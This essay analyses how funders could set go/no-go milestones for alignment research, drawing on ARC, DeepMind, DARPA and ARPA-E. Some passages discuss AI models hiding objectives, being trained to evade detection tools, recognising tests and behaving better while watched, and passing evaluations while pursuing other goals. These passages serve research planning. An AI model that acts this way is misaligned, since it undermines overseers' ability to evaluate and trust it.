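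DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders shows what such an experiment could look like. The team predicted that a classifier built on the autoencoder's features would cope better with unfamiliar data because people could interpret those features. The prediction was mostly wrong, and results on unlearning were similarly poor. The team cut back its research on the technique, and doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence without such tests. It does not report tying the decision to the results in advance, but a funder could have done so.

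The same case shows the risk of judging a whole idea by one prediction. Sparse autoencoders proved useful for discovering unexpected things, such as a model's internal representation of whether it knows facts about a person or place. A contract that ended all work on them after the classifier experiment would have ended this research too. A manager can learn from an experiment whether a prediction came true, but not whether the prediction was a fair test of the idea.

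Rival schools can reduce this risk by writing down their predictions before the experiment. If both expect the same result, the experiment won't help choose between them, and the manager should look for another. If they expect different results, the threshold can go between the two predictions, which is easier to defend than a round number.

The DeepMind team sets a time limit on curiosity-driven work, aiming for two weeks. Researchers then look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have learned, and if they can't find one, they move on. This is a gate without a numerical threshold. Two weeks is a rather short time to develop a new idea, and the team accepts that other researchers may need a different limit. It also says that when the available proxy tasks are extremely limited, it is usually best to wait for more capable models. A funder could also wait, and spend its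 money elsewhere in the meantime.

### Proving or disproving a theoretical result

Theoretical milestones seem to avoid the problem of proxies, since a proof is either valid or not. The work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, shows how far this is true. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if very rarely. The obvious method, running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes, is hopeless for very rare events.

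*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the alternative with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to detect it. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, using about three million runs in total.

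ARC's "matching sampling principle" generalises this hope. Roughly, the principle is that for any kind of network, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as well as random sampling can with the same amount of computing. A mechanistic method works from the network's structure, without assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Neyman and colleagues attribute most of ARC's unusually fast progress in 2025 to the shift to this more concrete goal.

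Under this principle, a natural threshold for a milestone is beating random sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, met this threshold for one simple type of network with random weights. Their algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. For a network of width n and a small enough target error ε, the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². In experiments on networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers, the algorithm was sometimes more than 100 times as accurate as sampling.

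Referees can check this theorem, but its contribution to safety is less clear. It covers networks with random weights, which have not learned anything, and treats the number of layers as fixed. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, which would extend the method to trained networks, to be much harder. A funder who released money for the theorem would still be taking the risk that the inductive step fails.

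ARC then turned the problem into a public contest. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* welcomes the chance to make progress on core problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics". Contestants submit an algorithm that estimates a random network's average output within a computing budget. AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest, gives this scoring rule, in which a lower score is better:

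score = mean squared error × max(0.5, computing used / budget)

An algorithm that uses the whole budget with an error of 0.010 scores 0.010. One that uses half the budget with an error of 0.012 scores 0.006 and wins. The floor of 0.5 stops inaccurate algorithms from winning by using very little of the budget, although 0.4 or 0.6 might also have worked.

ARC expected mechanistic methods to do best, but in the first phase, on networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, the leading methods tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase to help methods like ARC's compete, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That made sense for a contest meant to improve those methods, but it shows that even the threshold of "beat sampling" depends on which networks the organisers pick. In *Phase 1 Report,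 Submission 327801*, one contestant doubted that the metric was helping to solve the real problem.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* supplement the score with a separate prize, worth $20,000 in the second phase. ARC awards it at its discretion to the method that most improves understanding. A milestone could likewise combine a score that anyone can check with an expert judgement about whether the underlying idea matters.

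ARC also looked for a way to replace that judgement with mathematics, since "mechanistic" has no formal definition. The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1/N after N samples. If the errors are added up as N grows, the total is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC's researchers conjectured that some mechanistic method could always keep this total finite, and so do strictly better than sampling by this measure. If the conjecture had been true, researchers might have found mechanistic methods simply by searching for methods with a finite total, a task that suits AI systems.

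In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general conjecture. They used Lean, a proof-checking language, to confirm that it was valid, but had to decide for themselves whether it was a real obstacle or only exploited a loophole in their wording. They judged it a real obstacle and mostly closed that line of research, but considered it only a small setback for the matching sampling principle. They also noted that some known methods often beat sampling in the required way without being mechanistic, so a team could have met the formal target without serving its purpose.

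These researchers would have failed the milestone "prove the conjecture" because they found that it was false, but they would have met "prove or disprove the conjecture." The work took about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues now think it was a mistake to spend so much effort on a formal problem that AI systems would probably soon be able to solve. Funders should likewise expect that, as AI gets better at mathematics, solving a well-defined problem by a certain date will be weaker evidence of a team's value. More of that value will lie in choosing the right problem, which referees find harder to judge.

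Some parts of ARC's plan aren't ready for milestones of this kind. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center wrote that nobody had yet turned detecting when a model performs well for the wrong reasons into a well-defined conjecture. A first milestone there could be to state one. Another part of the plan is to describe the structure that training adds to a network. The researcher wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". This is nearly a stopping rule, but it still needs a deadline.

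### A worked plan for detecting hidden objectives

Suppose a manager wants to fund a tool that detects hidden objectives in AI models. The plan below turns this aim into three milestones for an award starting in January 2027. The numbers are invented.

| Date | Task | Baseline | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | Name the hidden objective in 100 models prepared by an outside examiner, with one guess each. Another 50 models have none. | An AI investigator with chat access only, expected to find 30% | The tool finds at least 20 points more, with at most 5 false alarms | It finds fewer than 10 points more |
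| 31 December 2027 | Repeat the test on 100 new models, which a rival group has spent three months training to evade the tool | The same investigator on the new models | The tool finds at least 10 points more | It finds no more than the baseline, even after one repair and a second attack |
| 30 June 2028 | Predict how models whose objectives nobody planted will act in 400 new situations | Predictions from reading the models' conversations, expected to be 60% correct | The tool's predictions are at least 10 points better | They are no better |

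If a result falls between the two rules, the team gets three more months and one more attempt with fresh models.

The first milestone uses a planted fact, the second an independent attack, and the third an experiment with agreed consequences. The examiner could create objectives that nobody planted by rewarding models for passing coding tests on which they can cheat, then see what the models learn to aim for. The planted-fact test comes first because it is the cheapest and because a tool that can't find planted objectives is unlikely to find others.

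The manager can justify using 100 models in the first test because both kinds of error are then fairly unlikely. A useless tool has about a 6 per cent chance of reaching the ten-point line by luck, and a tool that really adds 20 points has about a 7 per cent chance of falling below it, which would be a false stop. With 25 models, both chances would be more than 20 per cent. The manager can also justify a stopping line of ten points, since it makes the two errors about equally likely. A manager who thought a false stop much worse than the other error would set the line lower.

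The AuditBench results support two further choices. The examiner should plant the objectives in several ways, including at least one the team has never seen, because a tool can do well on one kind of training and poorly on another. The manager should also rerun the baseline at each gate with the best general-purpose AI then available. Otherwise the team would get credit for improvements in AI that had nothing to do with its tool.

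Other choices are largely arbitrary. The manager could have asked for 15 or 25 points instead of 20, given the rival group two months or six, or set the gates nine months apart. The dates may suit the funder's budget better than the research. Researchers also have no agreed way to work out how much better the third milestone's predictions would need to be before anyone should trust the tool on a more powerful model.

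The manager could justify the limit on false alarms, which otherwise looks just as arbitrary, by asking who will use the tool. Suppose 20 models in every 1,000 have a hidden objective, and the tool finds half of them while raising a false alarm on 10 per cent of the other 980. It would correctly flag 10 models and wrongly flag 98, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. A research team that could check each alarm in an hour might accept that, but a company that had to delay a release for several weeks after each alarm would need a much lower limit.

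## How research programmes have built their own metrics

The thresholds in that plan apply to a single team. A more ambitious funder could try to give the whole field a measure that its members accept. DARPA has tried this in AI at least four times: twice in speech recognition, once for explanations of what AI systems do, and most recently for decisions in battlefield medicine, which it scores for "alignment".

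### Numerical targets for speech

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, the head of ARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. Advisers including Licklider recommended 1,000 words under much easier conditions. According to the National Research Council, Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to the Speech Understanding Research programme and intended to fund another five. Researchers had almost no experience with connected speech, in which people do not pause between words, but the advisers still set precise targets. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, lists these targets alongside the results of the final tests in 1976. The best results came from Harpy, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University.

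| Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Many cooperative speakers of General American | Three men and two women |
| Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 training sentences each |
| 1,000 words, a highly artificial syntax and a narrow task | 1,011 words, searching for documents |
| Less than 10% semantic error | 5% |
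| About 300 million computer instructions per second of speech | 28 million |

A misheard word counted as a semantic error only if it changed the database query that the system produced.

Harpy did so well largely because its grammar allowed very few sentences. Its designers wrote down the requests for documents that a user could make, and a program took 13 hours to expand them into a network of 15,000 nodes. Each path through the network was one permitted sentence, spelled out as a sequence of sounds. To recognise a sentence, Harpy compared each segment of the recording in order with the network and kept only the paths that matched nearly as well as the best one. It usually had to check about 3 per cent of the nodes. Harpy would have interpreted any other request as the closest-sounding one in the network.

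The grammar allowed an average of 33 next words at any point in a sentence. This gave very roughly 33^7, or 4 × 10^10, possible seven-word sentences. There would have been about 10^21 if any of the 1,011 words could have come next.

### What Harpy proved

Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, called the programme one of the few cases in AI where researchers had fulfilled a five-year prediction on time and within budget. He had led the Carnegie Mellon work and was hardly neutral, but 184 test sentences are enough to make it fairly likely that Harpy's true error rate on this task was below 10 per cent. Still, some researchers and DARPA managers thought the programme had failed, and DARPA did not fund the second five years. The National Research Council attributes the dispute partly to the tests, because the programme began before anyone had settled the details of how to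 run them.

The targets specified the size of the vocabulary but put no number on how restrictive the grammar could be, which made systems hard to compare. HWIM, a system from the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman, understood questions about travel planning. It allowed an average of 196 possible next words at each point and got 56 per cent of its sentences wrong. It may have been a worse system than Harpy or had a harder task. Erman and colleagues wrote that researchers had no agreed way of adjusting for such differences.

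Carnegie Mellon's other system, Hearsay-II, shows how much the results depended on these details. Its error rate was 9 per cent with Harpy's grammar, just inside the target, but 26 per cent with a looser grammar that allowed 46 next words. The 9 per cent figure came from two mistakes in 22 sentences spoken by one man, and a third mistake would have put the system over the limit. Reddy gives an error rate of 16 per cent with the simpler grammar on a set of about 100 sentences. A manager with a strict 10 per cent rule could have passed or stopped Hearsay-II depending on which sentences the examiners picked.

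Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuously good device to show people. The computer scientist Mark Stefik drew a broader lesson from its end, warning against "prematurely imposing short-term goals and milestones on an underdeveloped field". His warning is close to the case against gating alignment research, but the programme only partly supports it. The targets favoured a design that Erman and colleagues expected to struggle with richer language, but the targets also gave a chance to an approach that most AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon did not favour.

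Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in April 1974, treated speech as a statistical process and searched for the most probable path through a network. Most of his colleagues were trying to give their systems the knowledge of grammar and meaning that they thought human listeners used. Dragon got 51 per cent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, compared with 69 per cent for the earlier Hearsay-I, and was five to ten times slower. A manager who held a stage-gate review that spring and expected results close to the final target would probably have stopped both. Harpy combined the best features of the two and met the target in 1976. Reddy credits this to a policy of building several "throw-away" systems to learn from. The five-year deadline left room for that policy, but annual accuracy thresholds might not have.

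### The common task method

DARPA began to fund speech recognition on a large scale again in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed beforehand on how to run the tests. The approach became known as the common task method. It usually works like this:

1. The funder and the researchers agree on a task and a scoring rule.
2. Every team gets the same recordings, with correct transcripts, to develop its system.
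3. An independent examiner keeps other recordings back and sends them out, without transcripts, on the day of the test.
4. The teams return what their systems produced, and the examiner scores all of it in the same way.
5. The teams meet to compare results and explain their methods, and then prepare for the next test.

In DARPA's speech programmes the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, helped to organise the tests, which took place every year. The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate:

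word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of words the system changed, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number actually spoken. If someone says "show me all recent papers" and the system writes "show all recent paper now", it has left out "me", changed "papers" and added "now", so the word error rate is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Two researchers can calculate the same rate even if they disagree about how people understand speech.

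Researchers also found a measure of task difficulty, which the 1971 targets had lacked. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned history, says that a group at IBM rejected vocabulary size as the measure and used "perplexity" instead. If a statistical model of the language gives a text of N words the probability P, the perplexity is P^(−1/N). Suppose the model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/10, 1/20 and 1/10. Their product is 1/4,000, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 4,000, or about 8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely words each time. Such a measure at least lets a manager see when a team has lowered its error rate by choosing an easier task.

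Some groups took part in these tests without being paid to, which is the best evidence that the tests gave the field common standards. The National Research Council names AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI among the groups that joined DARPA's contractors. Participants quickly adopted whichever techniques had done best, and companies soon put them into products. A shared test also helps managers avoid arbitrary thresholds, because they can compare each team with its rivals and with the previous year's best result.

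The same process may have narrowed the field. If everyone copies the winner each year, a method that needs five years to mature, as Dragon did in 1974, has little chance. Some critics saw the tests as a sign that DARPA had lost interest in basic research. It is also hard to say how much of the later progress came from the tests, since computers were becoming much faster and researchers had far more recorded speech.

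The metric worked partly because DARPA had made the goal easier to measure. The first programme aimed at systems that understood speech, while word error rate measures only whether a system wrote down the right words. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had argued in 1969 that recognisers would remain very limited unless they understood language almost as well as a native speaker. If he had been right, years of falling error rates would not have produced useful systems. But people wanted dictation software even though it could not understand speech. In 1997 Dragon Systems released a program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA had chosen a measurable part of the problem that was valuable on its own, which is less likely to be true of the measurable parts of alignment.

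### Scoring explanations

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, had a goal closer to those of alignment research. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, it aimed to help users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. There was no agreed measure of a good explanation, so DARPA made the psychology of explanation part of the research. Gunning's 2016 briefing for applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described one technical area for building systems that could explain themselves and another for a psychological model of explanation, along with test problems in data analysis and autonomous systems. Teams would therefore be building explanations while psychologists were still working out how to judge them.

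In a later briefing with the same title, Gunning (2017) listed six questions that a user might want to ask an AI system. Two are why the system made a particular decision and why it rejected the alternatives. Three concern its general record: when it works, when it fails and when it deserves trust. The last is how the user can correct a mistake.

Some of these are much easier to test than others. To test whether users know when a system fails, researchers can show them 100 new cases, ask them to predict which ones it will get wrong, and count the correct predictions. To test whether users know how to correct an error, researchers can ask them to correct one. For most neural networks, however, researchers cannot check users' answers about why the system made a particular decision, because they do not know the true reason themselves. They can ask users whether the explanation satisfied them,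 but a plausible false explanation might satisfy them just as well.

Trust is particularly risky to score. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give the aim as systems that users can "appropriately" trust. The adverb matters because users can also trust wrong answers. Take a hypothetical system that gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. With explanation A, users accept 76 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. With explanation B, they accept 72 of the right answers and only 6 of the wrong ones.

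| | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 95 | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Explanation B | 78 | 72 | 14 | 86 |

A team whose milestone was to increase trust would choose A, even though users would make 80 good decisions by accepting every answer. If the milestone were based on good decisions, it would choose B. But the researchers can count good decisions only because they know which of the 100 answers are right. In alignment, people most need explanations when they cannot check the answer themselves.

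### Scoring alignment with a medic

DARPA's In the Moment programme, launched in 2022, deals with triage decisions (which casualties to treat first) that have no agreed right answer. According to Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme aims to develop algorithms that share the decision-making attributes of trusted humans, along with a numerical alignment score. Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm.

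A triage scenario may have no correct choice, so DARPA asked instead which choice a particular medic would make, something researchers can find out. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which introduced a set of these scenarios, labels the possible choices as high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion. If the target is a risk-averse medic, the high choice becomes the correct one, and anyone can check whether the algorithm picked it.

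For the programme's own score, DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted humans realistic scenarios, measure how their attributes varied, and then see where an algorithm's answers to the same scenarios fell relative to theirs. As a simplified example, suppose a medic's answers place her at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 for "merit focus", the tendency to favour patients who were not to blame for the incident. Two algorithms' answers place them at 0.7 and 0.2. If the score is 1 minus the distance from the medic, the first algorithm scores 0.9 and the second 0.4.

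*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example of what a high score can mean. A thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both hurt, the thief more seriously. An unmodified language model treated the thief first. After researchers prompted it to weigh moral desert, it treated the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit". The second decision is better aligned with a medic who weighs moral desert, but worse aligned with one who considers only injuries.

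Kitware, which builds some of the algorithms, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second of the programme's two phases, on mass-casualty events, began in April 2025. The evaluation team has since tested whether the score predicts trust. McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Each participant answered questions that measured four attributes: merit focus, loyalty to their own unit, concern for their own safety, and whether they would search for more casualties or stay with the current ones. Participants then saw decisions by several algorithms, including one close to their own attributes, one far from them and an unmodified baseline, and rated how much they trusted each.

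The aligned algorithms matched their targets significantly better than the baseline on all four attributes, and the result held for different language models. When participants had to choose between the aligned algorithm and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. However, the correlation between the alignment score and the trust ratings was only about 0.22, which, when squared, suggests that alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The two findings are compatible because participants who had to choose could pick the aligned algorithm even if they preferred it only slightly or would not trust either with a patient.

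So the score is usable but a rather weak proxy for trust, which is itself a proxy for good care. Two features of the programme are still worth copying. First, DARPA had different companies measure human attributes and build the algorithms (DARPA, 2023), so the builders did not design the measure alone. The separation is incomplete, since Kitware staff are among the evaluation researchers. Second, McVay and colleagues checked the attribute questions against behaviour. People's answers predicted how they treated and evacuated casualties in a freer virtual-reality exercise, which is some evidence that the questions measure something real.

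This "alignment" has fairly little in common with the alignment of advanced AI. It is closest to what Jha and colleagues call task reliability, since it concerns whether a system does what a particular person would want. An algorithm that favours its own unit gets a high score if the medic does too, whatever anyone else thinks. The score also depends only on the algorithm's answers in the test, so a system that gave the medic's answers there and acted on other goals later could score perfectly. McVay and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They contrast their work with "universal and static" approaches to alignment and present it as a way of adapting a system to different users and tasks.

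### Whether alignment could have a common task

DARPA's experience suggests that a funder can build a lasting metric if the task has a correct answer that people can check, an examiner can withhold the test material, and a better score usually means more of what the funder wants. Speech transcription met all three conditions. Explanation and triage had a checkable answer only after researchers replaced the original question with a narrower one.

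Some alignment problems have checkable answers. An examiner knows which objective they planted in a model, and can see whether a model cheated on an impossible coding task. A funder could turn such problems into a common task by paying one organisation to prepare new models every year and inviting every school to test its tools on them. This would probably be more useful than separate milestones for each team, because it would show which tools work best on the same models and give teams less room to choose an easy version of the problem.

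Keeping a test hidden is harder in alignment research than it was in speech recognition, where the examiner only had to hide the recordings from the researchers. A recording is the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may notice the test and behave better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The examiner would therefore also have to stop the model from recognising the test, which gets harder as models improve.

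Alignment falls furthest short on the link between the score and the goal. Buyers of dictation software could tell within minutes whether it worked well, so a misleading metric would not have lasted long once products were on sale. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to check whether a good score on present models means that a much more powerful model will be safe, and a funder cannot provide one by writing a more precise scoring rule.

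The funder could test the link over shorter intervals. Teams could use their tools on this year's models to predict how next year's will behave, and submit the predictions to the examiner before those models exist. If the tools that scored best on the metric predicted no better than the others, the funder would have good reason to drop it. If they did predict better, that would be weaker evidence for keeping it, because the change to a system that can deceive its examiners may be unlike any earlier change.

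In 1971 ARPA's speech programme set its numerical targets but left the details of the test for later, so both sides could still argue about the test in 1976. An alignment funder could instead spend the first phase only on developing the test, have rival schools try to break it, and tie later funding to the scores only if they fail.

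## How go/no-go decisions are made

Even when rival schools accept a test, someone has to decide what happens to the teams that fail it. The fullest record of such decisions comes from ARPA-E, which gave consultants working on a 2017 review access to internal data from its first six years. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* reports the results.

### Red ratings at ARPA-E

Programme managers rated each project green, yellow or red every quarter. Green meant that the project was on track, yellow that it had missed milestones but could recover, and red that it had missed significant go/no-go milestones and might not recover. Of these quarterly ratings, 55 per cent were green, 38 per cent yellow and 7 per cent red.

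A red rating seldom led managers to end a project, so they were not treating go/no-go milestones as rules. About 39 per cent of projects had at least one red quarter, yet managers ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or 6 per cent. The total of 440 is doubtful, because the same chapter elsewhere counts 234 completed projects out of 471 started by the end of 2015. But even if 234 is right, managers ended only about 11 per cent early and let roughly three-quarters of the projects that ever turned red continue. All but three of the 25 were red when they ended, so managers rarely stopped a project without a red rating.

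The National Academies also tabulated how ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of ARPA-E projects rated red had a better rating three months later. If ARPA-E had ended every project after two red quarters in a row, it would have ended 66 of every 100 projects that turned red. Assuming the odds of recovery stayed the same, about 22 of those 66 would have improved by the following quarter if they had continued. The National Academies mention projects that recovered after several red quarters, and point out that a strict rule could end a project because its lead researcher was ill for a few months.

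The table probably overstates how well red projects were doing. It has no column for termination, so it covers only projects that continued into the next quarter. A manager could also improve a rating by making the milestone easier, without any technical progress.

At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17 per cent had such changes in at least a quarter of the periods measured, which means at least once a year. These figures are too low, because the database did not reliably record changes to a milestone's target or date. When a team missed a milestone, the manager tried to find out why, and might then postpone the milestone, lower its target or drop it. The manager might also make later milestones harder if a team met one easily.

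Goldstein and Kearney, the two consultants who analysed the data, later published their own study, *Know when to fold 'em* (2020). It describes the managers as holding "real options", meaning they could abandon, shrink or extend a project but did not have to. Managers used these options often, especially to change timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. On average, a project gained $0.2 million and half a year. ARPA-E's milestones seem to have served mainly to prompt managers to look closely at a project and judge it.

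### What the record leaves out

Nobody knows what the 25 terminated projects would have achieved. The data would look the same whether all of them would have failed or five would have succeeded.

Goldstein and Kearney found that projects with a reduced budget or a shortened timeline were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size. One explanation is that managers correctly identified the weaker projects. Another is that the cuts themselves reduced output, since a team that plans three years of work and gets two may have less to publish than a team that planned two years from the start. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a high tolerance for risk at the start, can make public research funding more productive. Their conclusion is plausible, but the finding does not show that the managers stopped the right projects.

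Goldstein (2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other clean-technology companies, and found that the funded start-ups had a strong advantage in patenting. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that a second National Academies review also found that companies that won awards went on to gain more patents and follow-on funding than unsuccessful applicants. But the winners got money and active management together, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of the gates from that of the money.

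To measure the effect of the gates, a funder would need to compare gated projects with similar ones that went through no gate, or that failed one and continued anyway. The National Academies think such a control group would be extremely difficult to create in a government programme. They also say that ARPA-E would have to record why managers changed each milestone.

### What an unreliable gate is worth

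Without such evidence, a funder can at least work out how reliable a gate needs to be. Suppose a line of research has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, meaning that it will succeed if the funder pays for both phases. Phase one costs 1 unit, phase two costs 4, and success is worth 60. If the manager funds both phases without a gate, the expected value is:

0.1 × 60 − 1 − 4 = 1.0

Now add a gate after phase one that sound lines pass 70 per cent of the time and unsound lines 30 per cent of the time. The chance of a pass is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34. If the manager pays for phase two only after a pass, the expected value rises:

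0.1 × 0.7 × 60 − 1 − 0.34 × 4 = 1.84

In 100 such projects, the gate would lose 180 units through three false stops, but the manager would save 264 units by not paying for the second phase of 66 of them.

If a weaker gate passes 55 per cent of sound lines of research and 45 per cent of unsound ones, stopping sound lines loses more value than stopping unsound ones saves. The expected value falls to 0.46, so a manager who followed this gate would do worse than one with no gate.

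The manager can avoid that loss by not obeying automatically. By the time of the gate, the money for phase one is gone whatever happens. If q is the chance that the line is sound given the result, continuing is worth 60q − 4 and stopping is worth nothing. The manager should therefore stop only if:

q < cost of phase two / value of success = 4/60 ≈ 6.7%

Bayes' rule gives q after a failure. For the 70/30 gate it is:

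(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 4.5%

This is below 6.7 per cent, so the manager should stop funding the line. Failing the 55/45 gate lowers q from 10 to 8.3 per cent, which is above 6.7 per cent, so the line is still worth funding.

| Gate | Chance of soundness after a failure | Expected value if the manager obeys |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| 70/30 | 4.5% | 1.84 |
| 55/45 | 8.3% | 0.46 |

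The right decision also depends on what success is worth. If it is worth 100 units, the threshold for continuing drops to 4 per cent, and the manager should continue even after a failure at the 70/30 gate. If it is worth only 40, the project loses 1 unit on average without a gate but gains 0.44 with the 70/30 gate. In that case, the gate makes a project with a low chance of success worth starting, which is the main economic argument for stage-gated funding.

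The cost of phase two includes whatever else the money could have achieved. If the same 4 units would buy other research worth 6, the threshold is 6/60, or 10 per cent. A funder who thinks solving alignment would prevent a catastrophe may put an enormous value on success, but that need not bring the threshold close to zero or mean the funder should never stop anything. If the other research is also on alignment, a higher value for success raises both numbers in the fraction.

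### Why the pass rates are unknown

A manager can use this rule without exact pass rates. The odds that the line is sound are 1 to 9 before the gate, and the threshold of 6.7 per cent equals odds of 1 to 14. A failure lowers the odds below the threshold only if sound lines fail less than 9/14, or about 64 per cent, as often as unsound ones. The 70/30 gate meets this condition, since sound lines fail 43 per cent as often there (30/70), but the 55/45 gate does not, since they fail 82 per cent as often (45/55).

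In battery research, a manager can estimate such figures from experience, because engineers have tested many cells early and later found out which designs worked. Alignment researchers cannot yet look back and see which methods kept a very powerful system safe. They also disagree about which past work was successful, so when a method fails its test, one school might think a sound method was wrongly rejected, while another thinks an unsound one was correctly rejected.

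Tests on current models may also be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. If that is right, many methods will look good on current models, including some that would fail on later models.

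The test could even favour the wrong research. A method that exploits a quirk of current models might do better on them than a more general but immature method. Suppose sound lines of research pass 40 per cent of the time and unsound ones 60 per cent. A failure then raises the chance that a line is sound from 10 to about 14 per cent, and a manager who follows the gate's result can expect to lose 0.92 units. Gaming pushes a gate towards favouring unsound lines if it helps them more than sound ones.

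A test can be useful even when its pass rates are uncertain. A manager who thinks the 70/30 and 55/45 gates equally likely can average them. Sound lines then pass 62.5 per cent of the time and unsound ones 37.5 per cent, and a line that fails has a 6.25 per cent chance of being sound, which is just low enough to stop. But if the manager thinks the backwards 40/60 gate is equally likely too, the average of all three is 55/45, and the manager should continue even after a failure. In a preparadigmatic field, whether to trust a failed milestone can therefore depend on how likely the manager thinks it is that the milestone is backwards.

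A funder could try to learn the pass rates by continuing to fund a random share of the projects that fail the gate. This would be fairly cheap, since each one would lose about 1.3 units on average at the 70/30 gate and gain 1 unit at the 55/45 gate. However, the funder would need to continue more than 200 failed projects to reliably tell a 4.5 per cent success rate from an 8.3 per cent one, so a programme with a few dozen projects would learn almost nothing. An alignment funder would also need some way to recognise success at the end of phase two.

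### One wrong metric for every project

The calculation so far covers a single project. A funder with many projects also has to consider whether errors in go/no-go decisions will be correlated across them.

Suppose a programme contains three sound lines of research, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being wrongly stopped. If each line faces a different test and the errors are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If all three instead face a single metric that has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly failing them all, the chance of losing all three is 30 per cent. The average number of lines wrongly stopped is 0.9 in both cases.

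If each success is equally valuable, the choice between separate tests and a shared metric matters little to the funder, because the average number of successes is the same. It matters a great deal if one good method would provide most of the value, because the chance that at least one sound line survives is about 97 per cent with separate tests and 70 per cent with the shared metric. The manager might not notice that the shared metric has wrongly rejected sound lines, since most of the projects that fail are unsound.

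One flawed measure can lead a funder to misjudge several lines of research at once. This nearly happened in ARPA's first speech programme, where a strict accuracy rule in 1974 would probably have ended both of the systems that Harpy drew on. It could happen in alignment if every team used a benchmark that models had learned to recognise as a test. A funder can also end several lines with a single decision, as ARIA did when it cancelled a phase of its Safeguarded AI programme.

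A shared test is useful for comparing tools, but it is risky as the only reason for stopping work on them. A manager could also let each team name one other test on which it expects to do well, and cut a team's funding only if it fails both. Some teams will pick an easy test, which makes it more likely that projects that should have been stopped will continue, so a rival should have to agree that the choice is reasonable.

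### Judgement and expert panels

If no metric is good enough to settle a go/no-go decision, the obvious alternative is to let the programme manager decide. The best evidence on managers' judgement comes from ARPA-E's initial selection of projects. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) found that projects managers had chosen despite low review scores did as well on average as the others by short-term measures. Managers tended to choose proposals on which reviewers disagreed, particularly if at least one reviewer strongly supported them, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called "creative".

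So the managers could overrule the reviewers without any visible loss, and the agency got a more unusual set of projects. This doesn't show that the managers were better judges than the reviewers. The evidence also comes from decisions about proposals, whereas a manager at a gate has a year of results and perhaps a working relationship with the team that makes it harder to say no.

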